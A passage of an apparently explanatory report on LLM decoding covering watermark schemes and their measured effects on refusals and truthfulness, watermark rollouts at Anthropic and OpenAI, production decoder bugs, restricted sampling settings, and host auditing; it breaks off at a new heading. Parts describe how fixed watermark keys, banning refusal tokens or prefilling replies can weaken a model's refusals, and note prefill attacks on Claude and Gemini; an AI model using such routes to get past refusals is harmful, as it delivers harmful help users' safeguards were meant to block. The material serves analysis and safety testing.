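| Scheme | Chance of compliance, least favorable seed | Chance of compliance, most favorable seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, $\delta = 2$, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 1.5% | 45% | 15% |
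| One tournament round | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| Gumbel | 0% | 100% | 10% |

The Gumbel scheme's token probabilities vary the most from seed to seed, but it is still distortion-free because the definition covers only the average over seeds, and only for one answer at a time. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, call this weak distortion-freeness. The strong kind requires the average to match the unwatermarked model for any set of answers taken together, so that several answers vary as much as they would without a watermark. They prove that no watermark can achieve this when seeds repeat, because a watermark that did would leave no signal to detect.

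A provider cannot avoid repeats by using a new key for every answer, because the detector would have to try every key. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts with one key, it would wrongly flag about 63% with a hundred.

A watermark can eliminate variety between answers to the same prompt. If a user sends the same prompt ten times to an unwatermarked model that complies 10% of the time, the chance of at least one compliant opening is 65%. Under a Gumbel watermark with one key, all ten answers are identical, so that chance falls to 10% and a "regenerate" button is useless. This makes it harder to get past a refusal by asking again, though rewording the request might give new random numbers.

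SynthID-Text partly addresses the problem by not applying the watermark when the last few tokens have already occurred in the same answer. It can also check earlier answers for these repeats, but this makes the watermark somewhat harder to detect. The configuration that Dathathri and colleagues tested, which Google then put into Gemini, guarantees unchanged probabilities for single answers but somewhat reduces the variety between answers.

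### The 2026 rollout

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that about 190 organizations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have signed a voluntary code of practice that accepts watermarking as one way to do this.

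Anthropic signed too, and explained its method on August 14 in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text in which the key and a few preceding words determine the random choice between suitable next words. The company says that the watermark identifies no user or organization, and that code generally carries less of it because code leaves fewer choices. Some users canceled their subscriptions in response to the announcement, and a tool that claimed to remove the watermark collected more than ten thousand stars on GitHub within a week, although there was no published evidence that it worked.

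The rollout began with new models and has since reached many older ones. The current list in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* covers these:

- Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2
- Opus 3, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5
- Sonnet 4.5, 4.6, 5 and 5.5
- Haiku 4.5 and 5.5

The watermark may be unreliable on six of the older models if a customer changes the temperature or truncation. Detection is in private preview for regulators, researchers, media and some other organizations.

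Anthropic watermarks text worldwide. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka asked why, since a company can change the decoder without retraining the model and could apply the change only to EU users. A reader replied that a provider cannot know where a text will end up. Anthropic says it does so because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region.

In October, OpenAI began using a system called textGrain to watermark text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex for users in the EU, and API customers anywhere can opt in (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the system detects about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.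 In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations and says researchers will get access to detection first.

### Evidence that quality holds up

Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but its post gives no figures. The post also cites Google's live experiment, in which Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared ratings on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, both well within chance. In a smaller test with 3,000 questions, human raters saw no difference in quality between marked and unmarked answers by Gemma 7B. A study published by the European Commission (2026) also concluded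 that marking methods do not significantly lower text quality.

Nobody outside Anthropic can compare Claude with and without its watermark, so Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They generated three answers to each of 500 open-ended questions: a watermarked one, an unwatermarked one from the same random seed, and an unwatermarked one from a different seed. The watermark changed the prose no more than a new seed did. A judge model rated most pairs as ties, and the watermarked answers' overall win rate was 50.1% for Gemma and 51.5% for Llama.

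The results for code were less consistent. On 364 programming problems, Gemma's share of correct programs was 61.4% without the watermark and 61.8% with it. Llama's fell from 63.8% without the watermark to 60.7% with it, a drop that chance would not easily explain. Yet the detector could hardly distinguish marked code from unmarked code, and between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark.

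### Evidence that alignment shifts

In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) examined how watermarking affects truthfulness and refusals. Their main tests ran Phi-3-Mini, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1, each without a watermark, with a KGW green list and with a Gumbel watermark. They used 3,819 harmful prompts, 680 harmless prompts that sound risky, and the questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

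Truthfulness fell for all four models, and more under KGW than under Gumbel. The effect on refusals depended on the model. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers but refused more harmless requests, by 14.2% under KGW and 43.5% under Gumbel. Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless requests, by 7.0% under KGW and 9.1% under Gumbel, but its unsafe answers rose by 1.2% and 3.9%. Llama and Mistral also became less safe, and their refusals of harmless requests barely changed. The paper does not make clear whether these figures are percentage points or changes relative to the unmarked model.

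The larger models Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B also gave more unsafe answers with either kind of watermark. Truthfulness dropped substantially for Mistral-Small but hardly at all for Gemma-27B or Qwen2.5-14B. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, KGW affected safety less in larger models, while Gumbel affected it more.

### Can both be right?

The KGW results do not conflict with Anthropic's claim, because Claude's watermark belongs to the other family. A green list distorts the probabilities by design, and the earlier example, in which a probability rises from 10% to 15%, shows how that can weaken refusals.

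The Gumbel results are harder to explain. If a scheme is distortion-free, then averaged over keys, it cannot change the mean score of the answers on any measure that rates each answer separately. Verma and colleagues suggest that the watermark constrains the randomness of sampling and so alters the path each text takes, but different paths alone cannot change that mean.

A fixed key could. Suppose that refusing depends on one choice between two openings, and that the model gives the refusal a probability of $p$. Under the Gumbel scheme, the decoder refuses when

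$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{\ln r_{\text{refuse}}}{\ln r_{\text{comply}}}$$

The right-hand side depends only on the key and the tokens just before the answer. In a chatbot, a fixed marker opens the model's turn, so those tokens are often the same for every prompt. If the numbers are 0.5 for refusal and 0.95 for compliance, the model complies with every request that it would normally refuse less than 93% of the time. If the two numbers are swapped, it refuses every request that it would normally refuse more than 7% of the time. A single key could therefore make a model comply too often or refuse too often across a whole benchmark, and adding thousands of prompts would not average this out.

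This would fit the pattern in the results, since different models open with different tokens and would get different numbers from the same key. It is still a guess, because the paper does not break its results down by key. The shift could also come from random numbers that repeat within an answer, which can bias the text. Dathathri and colleagues mention loops as one result of this repetition. The researchers' software also includes a modified Gumbel scheme that is not distortion-free, and if any of the single-answer tests used it, some of the shift would be ordinary distortion.

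SynthID-Text could have the same weakness, because after 30 rounds a given seed gives one of two options nearly all the probability. Llama's drop of three points on code might be an example, since the configuration was supposed to be distortion-free. Anthropic compares its method to a board game in which players read their moves from the digits of pi, starting at a random digit, instead of rolling dice. The random start matters because if the key and the preceding words alone fix the starting digit, every game that opens the same way gets the same rolls. Anthropic has not disclosed whether it varies the seed in some other way.

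The tests also measured different things, and user ratings are a poor measure of how often a model refuses harmful requests. If one request in a thousand were harmful, and the watermark lowered the refusal rate for those requests by two percentage points, 0.002% of all responses would change. That is a tenth of the difference in thumbs-down rates that Google treated as noise. Some users who got harmful help might also give it a thumbs-up.

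Temperature and model size could also matter. Verma and colleagues saw an appreciable effect only at temperatures above 0.6, and many products use settings not far from that. Dathathri and colleagues point out that more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer next tokens, which leaves less randomness for a watermark to use. This is a reason to expect smaller effects in Claude or Gemini, though the growing effect of Gumbel on Qwen2.5 casts doubt on that.

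No published study since the rollout appears to have tested refusals under SynthID-Text. Verma and colleagues did not include the scheme. Nemecek and colleagues did, but they dropped every prompt that drew a refusal. On one model that was only four of the 500 prompts, because the questions were harmless. The test would be easy to run on an open model by sending harmful and harmless requests with and without the watermark, then repeating the test with several keys.

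### Resampling as a remedy

Verma and colleagues propose to repair the damage by generating two to four watermarked answers and returning the best one. A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, makes the choice. If its scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the better of two answers scores on average

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56\,\sigma$$

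more than a single one. Further answers add less and less.

The method needs different answers to the same prompt, but a Gumbel watermark with a fixed key always produces the same one. The researchers therefore add the Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities but sample from the result instead of taking the highest value. The watermark is then no longer distortion-free. They calculate that a token's probability falls from 90% to about 82%. If the model is choosing between two openings, one refusing and one complying, a 10% chance of compliance therefore rises to about 18% before the reward model is applied.

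In their tests, the reward model more than made up for this. With four candidates, every model was at least about as truthful as without a watermark, and the models often gave fewer unsafe answers. Detection became only slightly less reliable. For Llama with the Gumbel scheme, the share of marked texts that the detector missed rose from 2.5% to 3.3% with two candidates. Picking the most fluent answer instead of the one with the highest reward did not reliably help.

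However, the unmarked models in this comparison generated only one response per prompt. Picking the best of four would probably improve their results too, so the comparison shows that a reward model can outweigh the harm from watermarking, but not that it removes the harm. The operator also pays for two to four times as much generated text.

An option that needs less computation might be to leave the first few tokens of each answer unmarked. Detection uses hundreds of tokens, so it would lose little. Ordinary sampling would then choose the opening tokens, which strongly influence whether the model refuses. Neither Verma and colleagues nor Nemecek and colleagues tested this.

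## Failures of the decoder in production

Bugs in the serving software can accidentally change which tokens the decoder chooses, as a watermark does by design. A few companies have published accounts of such bugs.

A decoder can produce bad output without having a bug. GPT-4o mini wrote "online" in Russian because a user had banned the English word, Qwen2.5-Coder broke its JSON because a repetition penalty applied to brackets, and a JSON mask can produce endless whitespace. In all three cases, the software follows its settings. In the incidents below, the software did something its engineers had not intended, and users got output from a served distribution that nobody had chosen.

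### ChatGPT's gibberish

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with nonsense. According to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT goes off the rails with gibberish answers* (2024), some answers mixed Spanish and English unintelligibly, and others contained made-up words or repeated phrases over and over. Before OpenAI explained the problem, users discussed the temperature setting. ITPro's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why* quotes one who called output at temperatures above 1.5 "almost completely unstable". Their suspicion was reasonable because too high a temperature produces similar symptoms.

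OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the failure to an optimization that introduced a bug into the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The chosen numbers were only slightly wrong, but a neighboring number can stand for an unrelated word, and every wrong token became part of the input for the next one. OpenAI adds that inference kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, produced incorrect results in certain GPU configurations. It is not entirely clear whether the faulty kernels drew the tokens or computed the logits. If they computed the logits, the fault occurred just before the decoder.

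According to its log, OpenAI identified the cause seven minutes after opening the incident, and the service was back to normal after about seven and a half hours. The company did not publish how many users got garbled answers.

### Two faults in Claude's token selection

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that affected Claude in August and September 2025 and took weeks to resolve. One bug, unrelated to the decoder, sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. In the worst hour, it misdirected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. This made the other two bugs harder to see.

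Both failures were on Google's TPUs, one of three types of chip that run Claude. On August 25, Anthropic deployed a wrong configuration to the TPUs, and a performance optimization began to give high probability to tokens that should have been rare. English answers sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters (Anthropic's example is the Thai greeting "สวัสดี"), and code contained obvious syntax errors. Engineers reversed the change on September 2.

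The other bug dates back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature 0. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, moved some operations to 32 bits to save time. As a result, operations that should have agreed on the most likely token disagreed. As a simplified example, suppose one operation finds that the highest probability is 0.638, and a second keeps only tokens that reach this value. If the second reads the probability in 16 bits, it rounds it to 0.6367 and discards the most likely token.

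Anthropic put a workaround in place for a precision problem that could make the decoder lose the most likely token. In late August 2025, it rewrote the sampling code to fix the problem properly and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. This one was in the compiler and affected the method for finding the likeliest tokens. Claude's models run across dozens of chips, so sorting all the probabilities is slow, and Anthropic used a faster, approximate version of top-k instead. The approximation was supposed to make errors only among the least likely tokens, but for certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), the compiler bug made it return completely wrong results, and the decoder could again lose the most likely token.

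The table shows which models had each fault.

| Model | Rare tokens made likely | Faulty approximate top-k |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1 | August 25–28 | Not reported |
| Sonnet 4 | August 25 – September 2 | Suspected but never reproduced; reversed as a precaution |
| Haiku 3.5 | Not reported | Confirmed; reversed September 4 |
| Opus 3 | Not reported | Suspected from user reports; reversed September 12 |

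Losing the top token has the same effect as banning it with a logit bias, so it does the most damage where the model is most certain. Unlike a fixed logit bias, this bug removed whichever token was most probable each time it occurred. If it occurred at the first word of a refusal, it would have the same effect as an attacker banning "I cannot". Anthropic did not report any such case.

Anthropic repaired the decoder by switching to exact top-k and moving more of the calculation to 32 bits, which slightly reduced efficiency. It also worked with the compiler's developers on a fix. The repair slightly changed the served distribution because exact top-k can include different tokens near the top-p threshold. Anthropic notes that in rare cases users may benefit from choosing a new top-p value.

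### Why the evaluations missed them

Before a change reaches everyone, Anthropic runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and tries the change on a small group of users. None of this caught the faults. The postmortem says the evaluations were too noisy and Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where something had gone wrong. Because each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

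Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs. By September 9, the company had announced fixes for two of them but was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1.

A rough calculation shows how little a general benchmark can do here. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop $d$ in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

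$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,a(1-a)}{d^2}$$

independent answers from each version of the software, where $a$ is the normal accuracy. If a model normally gets 80% right and the fault turns 0.25% of all answers from right to wrong, $n$ is about 400,000. A test for the symptom itself is far more sensitive. If 0.25% of answers to English questions contain Thai characters, and a healthy system never produces them, then 1,000 answers have a 92% chance of including at least one.

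Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. These tests would have caught the first fault, but probably not the second, because a decoder that takes the second-best token usually still produces plausible English. A more direct check would feed known logits into the decoder and compare its choices with an exact calculation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the commenter Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of such unit tests. Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug prints its results but does not check them.

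Hearn has a point, though a unit test might have passed anyway. The top-k bug occurred only intermittently, depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A small test run in isolation could easily miss the conditions that triggered it. Anthropic's other remedy, running quality evaluations continuously on the live systems, covers those conditions but requires evaluations sensitive enough to detect the bug.

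### Korean in the middle of a Codex answer

The clearest published case of a deliberate decoder change that led to misbehavior is OpenAI's coding agent Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the Codex team's week-long investigation of complaints that the product had become worse since mid-September. Codex used a form of constrained decoding, and a subtle bug in it produced token sequences that were unusual for the model. The model then sometimes switched languages mid-answer. OpenAI estimated that this happened in fewer than 0.25% of sessions and announced a fix within days.

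In OpenAI's published example, Codex explains in English where a program calls a certain function, then ends with a sentence in Korean. That sentence is a sensible suggestion for what to change if the user removes the function, so only the language is wrong, whereas Claude's Thai greeting was a token that didn't belong there. This is consistent with a fault that puts a few odd tokens into the text, after which the model continues competently from them in the wrong language.

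Tibo does not explain what was odd about the tokens. The constraint may have led the decoder to spell ordinary text with an unusual combination of tokens. Most words can be split into tokens in several ways, but a model is trained mainly on one of them. Text that looks normal to a reader can therefore consist of token sequences that were rare or absent in the model's training data.

Constraining the output was deliberate, but the effect came from the faulty implementation, so the incident is weak evidence against constrained decoding itself. The incident also explained only a small part of the complaints. The team found no single large cause for a decline in Codex. It did find that results were slightly worse on some older hardware, which the team removed, and that accuracy fell in long sessions, where the software repeatedly replaces the conversation with a summary.

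### Goblins

A model's odd habit with particular words can look like a decoder problem even when the decoder isn't the cause. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more often. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to training, although a stray logit bias could have had the same effect.

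The best early clue was that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response there as elsewhere. OpenAI examined the reward that trained the personality and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to score answers with goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same task without them. The personality's prompt, which asked for playful language, could also explain part of the difference.

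The habit spread because training does not confine a rewarded style to the prompt that earned the reward. As creature words became more common with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the model's answers then became examples for further training, which reinforced the habit. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become more common. A faulty decoder would be unlikely to favor words related by meaning, because its rules act on token numbers.

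OpenAI could not fix this by restoring an earlier version of its software. It withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. For that model, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. It could have banned the words with logit biases, but such bans risk blocking legitimate uses, and most mentions of frogs in the data turned out to be legitimate.

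### How engineers trace a strange answer to its cause

The same symptom can come from the weights, the decoder, the hardware or the product built around the model. For example, *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) found that models often reply in the wrong language, such as English for an Arabic prompt, even when the serving software has no fault. If a model that normally writes English reliably suddenly switches to another language, a fault is more likely, but the switch doesn't show what the fault is.

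The most informative test is to run the same weights with a simple, trusted decoder. If the problem remains, it is in the weights or the prompt. If it disappears, the engineer can add back one optimization at a time until it returns. Rounding can also change a token, even when the software has no bug. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example that a computer evaluates $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. Different hardware or batch sizes can change the order of such additions. A single mismatched token is therefore weak evidence of a bug, but losing the most probable token when it led by a wide margin does suggest one.

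*DiFR* (2025) makes this kind of comparison stricter by replaying a model's inference with the same random numbers, and it can detect subtle misconfigurations. But its tests did not cover speculative decoding or constrained decoding, and Codex's bug was in the latter.

Engineers often don't have a failing example to replay, and finding one is most of the work. The Codex team extended its feedback command to trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. It moved all of OpenAI's staff to the same setup as customers, removed over 60 feature flags, and ran evaluations on each type of hardware. It also compared the raw tokens that different versions of its interface had sent to the model over several months. The only difference was two extra line breaks around the description of the tools, which didn't matter.

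Problems that look like decoder failures sometimes have causes outside the decoder. In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse at coding. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company could rule out its inference software immediately and found three causes in the product. It had lowered the default reasoning effort. It had also told the model to keep its texts short, which cut the score on one evaluation by 3%. Both changes worked as designed but had worse effects than expected. The third cause was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. To users, the result looked much like the previous year's decline, and Anthropic again could not reproduce it in its evaluations at first.

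### Failures that stay out of the record

These accounts exist because users complained loudly and a company chose to explain what happened, but often there is only a notice. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) reports that some customers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra began to receive incomplete, malformed or unexpected responses on August 14, 2026, and that the problem lasted about 11 hours. The symptoms would fit a decoder fault, but the notice gives no cause.

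Public bug reports from open-source engines give a less selective view. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs in five engines, including vLLM and llama.cpp. Most led to crashes, which are easy to notice, but 102 affected the text the engine produced. Of these, 37 produced garbled characters, 20 meaningless text, 17 outputs that varied even with all randomness switched off, 15 answers of abnormal length and 13 repetition.

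A few of the bugs were clearly in the decoder. llama.cpp offers a sampling method called Mirostat, which adjusts its truncation during generation to keep the text about equally surprising throughout. Requests processed at the same time shared the running value that Mirostat uses for this, so one user's text could change the truncation applied to another's. In vLLM, the random number generators on different machines running parts of the same model fell out of sync. Liu and colleagues counted bugs, not affected users, so their figures don't show how often a user would get a bad answer.

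The best evidence on how often these failures occur in commercial services comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which examined Microsoft's generative AI incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. Among the severe incidents, 14.5% involved bad output from a service that seemed to be working normally. The study doesn't separate decoder faults from other causes, such as worn-out GPUs that produced gibberish. It does confirm that automatic monitoring is weak for generative AI services, where people reported 38.3% of incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services.

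Relying on user reports biases the record toward failures that annoy people. None of the accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic mentions a change in how often a model refused harmful requests. In Microsoft's data, 3.8% of the severe incidents involved faulty content filters, which could let harmful text through or block harmless requests, but these filters are not part of the decoder. Decoder faults may rarely affect refusals, or it could equally be that nobody noticed when they did. A bug that lowered a model's refusal rate from 98% to 97% would leave its answers fluent, and users who got the harmful help they wanted would be unlikely to report it. By the formula above, a company would need to send between 3,000 and 4,000 harmful requests to each version of its software to detect such a change reliably.

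## Who sets the decoder and how outsiders can check it

When ChatGPT and Claude produced odd text in 2024 and 2025, customers could complain but had no way to inspect the decoder. Up to four parties stand between a model's weights and the person reading its answers, and most of them see little beyond their own settings.

| Party | Can usually change | Can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer serving its own model | Everything, including the watermark and the list of settings that customers may use | Everything |
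| Company hosting someone else's model | The serving engine, numerical precision and default settings, within any terms the developer imposes | Its own setup and the settings customers send |
| Application builder | Whatever the interface accepts, such as an output schema or a temperature | The settings it sent, but often not how the host applied them |
| End user | What the application offers, such as a "regenerate" button | The text |
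| Anyone running open weights | Everything | Everything about their own copy |

Customers can't tell from a model's name who runs its decoder. Google Cloud offers one version of Claude that Anthropic operates and another that Google manages, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Anthropic still controls part of the decoder on other companies' clouds, since its watermark also covers supported models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's.

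Whoever chooses the defaults has a lot of influence, because many requests leave settings blank. According to Modular's documentation, its serving software fills a blank from the configuration published with the model or, if that provides no value, from its own defaults. Two hosts can therefore treat the same request differently. In May 2025, Anthropic lowered the default top-p in its interface from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models, to improve answers and reduce tool errors. AWS's *Request and Response*, a page about Claude on Amazon's cloud, lists the default as 0.999. The page may be out of date, or Amazon may use a different cutoff. If the tokens between the two cutoffs held 0.5% of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer generated at the 0.999 setting would contain two or three of them on average.

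### Anthropic's narrower interface

Anthropic began restricting sampling settings in 2025, when it stopped customers from setting temperature and top-p together on Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. In 2026 it went further by removing options, and requests that use a removed option now return an error.

| Date in 2026 | Model or software | Change |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Opus 4.6 | Rejects prefills |
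| April 16 | Opus 4.7 | Also rejects non-default temperature, top-p and top-k, and fixed token budgets for reasoning |
| May 28 and June 30 | Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | Reject the same sampling settings |
| August 20 | Anthropic's Python library | Drops the three sampling settings from its standard methods |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Reject forced tool calls |
| September 22 and 28 | Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Reject forced tool calls |
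| October 7 | Haiku 5.5 | Can reject prefills and sampling settings |

Anthropic explains in *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* that it rejects forced tool calls because they would skip the thinking the model always does before it answers. The model would then reason inside the tool's arguments, which makes the arguments worse. Anthropic gives no reason in its release notes or migration guides for rejecting prefills or sampling settings.

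Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms that all three restrictions still apply to its newest models. It suggests replacing a prefill with a system prompt instruction, and a forced tool call with an instruction that names the tool. Customers can still enforce a schema through structured outputs, where the model can still refuse.

OpenAI and Google set different limits on what developers can control. OpenAI's function-calling guide describes an option that requires the model to call a tool. LiteLLM, a gateway that translates requests between companies' formats, converts that option into Anthropic's equivalent, so a request that requires a tool call works on Fable 5 but fails on Fable 5.1. OpenAI has also offered logit biases on some models, while Anthropic never has.

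Li and colleagues were able to prefill Google's Gemini 3 Flash in their attack tests. TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, a guide to a programming library, includes an example that sends a temperature and a top-p value to Gemini 3.1 Pro. This shows that the library passes these settings on, but not that Google applies them. The evidence on OpenAI and Google is patchy and partly concerns older models, but Anthropic's newest models seem to give customers the fewest controls.

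### Predictability and its price

When customers of the same model can change fewer settings, their decoders are more alike, so a problem that one customer finds is more likely to affect the others. Customers can't accidentally raise the temperature until the text becomes incoherent. Attackers can no longer prefill the start of the model's reply, and developers can no longer force a tool call that leads an agent to invent a missing order number.

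Developers lose guarantees when they have to rely on instructions. A prefilled brace always appears at the start of the answer, while an instruction to begin with a brace only makes one more likely. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 reliably follows explicit instructions to use a tool. Structured outputs restore the guarantee for JSON, but on Fable 5.2 they are unavailable to organizations that manage their own encryption keys, so these customers have to check the format in their own code.

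ProAndMax complained in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* that Anthropic had removed prefills without a deprecation period. In *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity describes Claude sessions that failed after several normal turns, with a message that prefills were not supported. One failed session had used 130 credits. The user suspected that the tool had put one of the model's own messages last in the conversation.

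Greedy decoding (temperature 0) removes most of the variation between outputs, but customers of the newest Claude models can no longer request it. This loss matters less for repeatability than it may seem. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026) relays Anthropic's warning that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs, and *DiFR* cites a test in which 1,000 greedy runs of the same prompt on the open model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different answers.

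Researchers may lose the most, because they cannot use Claude Fable 5.2 to repeat Larsen's temperature experiment or Li and colleagues' prefill attack. Li's team ran the attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic scheduled for retirement from its own interface on November 30, 2026. Customers also have less power to undo a change they dislike. After the 2025 change to top-p, they could set the old value themselves, but the newest models would reject that request.

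None of this applies to open-weight models. A developer can publish recommended settings with a model, but anyone who downloads it can ignore them. Researchers can still study the full range of settings on these models, though the results may not carry over to Claude. Attackers have the same freedom, so restricting the interface protects only models whose weights stay private.

### Settings that fail silently

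A developer who gets an error at least learns that the setting had no effect. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, instead ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k that a customer sends for Opus 4.7, and the request succeeds.

Suppose a researcher uses OpenRouter to compare how often Opus 4.7 refuses at temperatures 0 and 1. Both sets of answers come from the same distribution, so the researcher may conclude that temperature has no effect on refusals. Similarly, if a developer sets the temperature to 0 to get consistent data from invoices, the decoder keeps sampling as usual despite the setting.

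A developer can check whether a temperature setting of 0 is being applied by asking an open-ended question twenty times at that setting and comparing the first words of the answers. If the model's most likely first word has a probability of 0.8, ordinary sampling would produce it all twenty times only about 1% of the time. Greedy decoding would do so nearly always, apart from occasional rounding differences between close candidates. The test is less useful for detecting a mild top-p cutoff, which changes too few tokens to show up in twenty answers.

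Compatibility software can also hide a mismatch. ProAndMax wrote a wrapper that converts a prefill into an instruction to start the answer that way. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes a framework for building agents that instead adds a user message after the prefill. With either fix, old code runs without an error, but the model no longer has to continue from the prefilled text. A safety researcher who ran a prefill attack through either tool would not be testing that attack, and might overestimate the model's resistance to it.

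Services can also accept values that make no sense. Microsoft's service used to accept requests with a top-p of 0, which Microsoft told a customer describes an empty set of tokens. The service now rejects these requests. Microsoft calls this a change in enforcement, not in the model's behavior, but it stopped the customer's program from working.

Anthropic's interface drops some of a model's earlier reasoning without returning an error, though this reasoning is not a sampling setting. If a conversation moves from Fable 5.1 to an older model, the interface removes Fable's reasoning before passing the conversation to the older model, and reports this only to customers who opt in. On several newer models, it also removes reasoning that came from an unlinked account. Anthropic says this second rule exists because reasoning can contain private information and because the rule makes it harder to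 train rival models on harvested transcripts.

### Comparing a host with the original weights

Checking a host thoroughly requires a reference to compare it with, and for an open model the published weights can serve as one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) showed in *Model Equality Testing* how to make this comparison without the host's help.

The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. The test then measures the similarity $k$ of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they match. The distance between host and reference is

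$$D = \bar{k}_{\text{ref,ref}} + \bar{k}_{\text{host,host}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{ref,host}}$$

where each bar is an average over pairs of answers. If the host serves the original distribution, the three averages are about equal and $D$ is close to zero. Suppose instead that the host secretly lowers the temperature. Its answers might match each other at 30% of positions, while reference answers match each other, and the host's, at 20%. The distance is then 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1. To judge whether a distance could be chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often the shuffled groups differ as much.

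In simulations with 25 prompts, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%, so it would typically miss about a quarter of them. It was much worse at distinguishing a model stored at 16-bit precision from the same model at 32 bits.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services through which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A service failed only if its outputs differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the model. Eleven failed, including every one from Perplexity. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect outputs.

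One set of examples looks like the result of a decoder difference. When asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, the reference model named different publishers and years, while three answers from Perplexity all gave St. Martin's Press, New York, 1988. Gao and colleagues conclude that Perplexity served a less varied distribution, which would fit a lower temperature or stricter truncation, but the test cannot identify the cause. A different distribution is also not necessarily worse, since distance from the reference was only moderately related to differences in coding accuracy. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test, though according to the paper nobody there saw the results before publication.

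### Checking individual tokens

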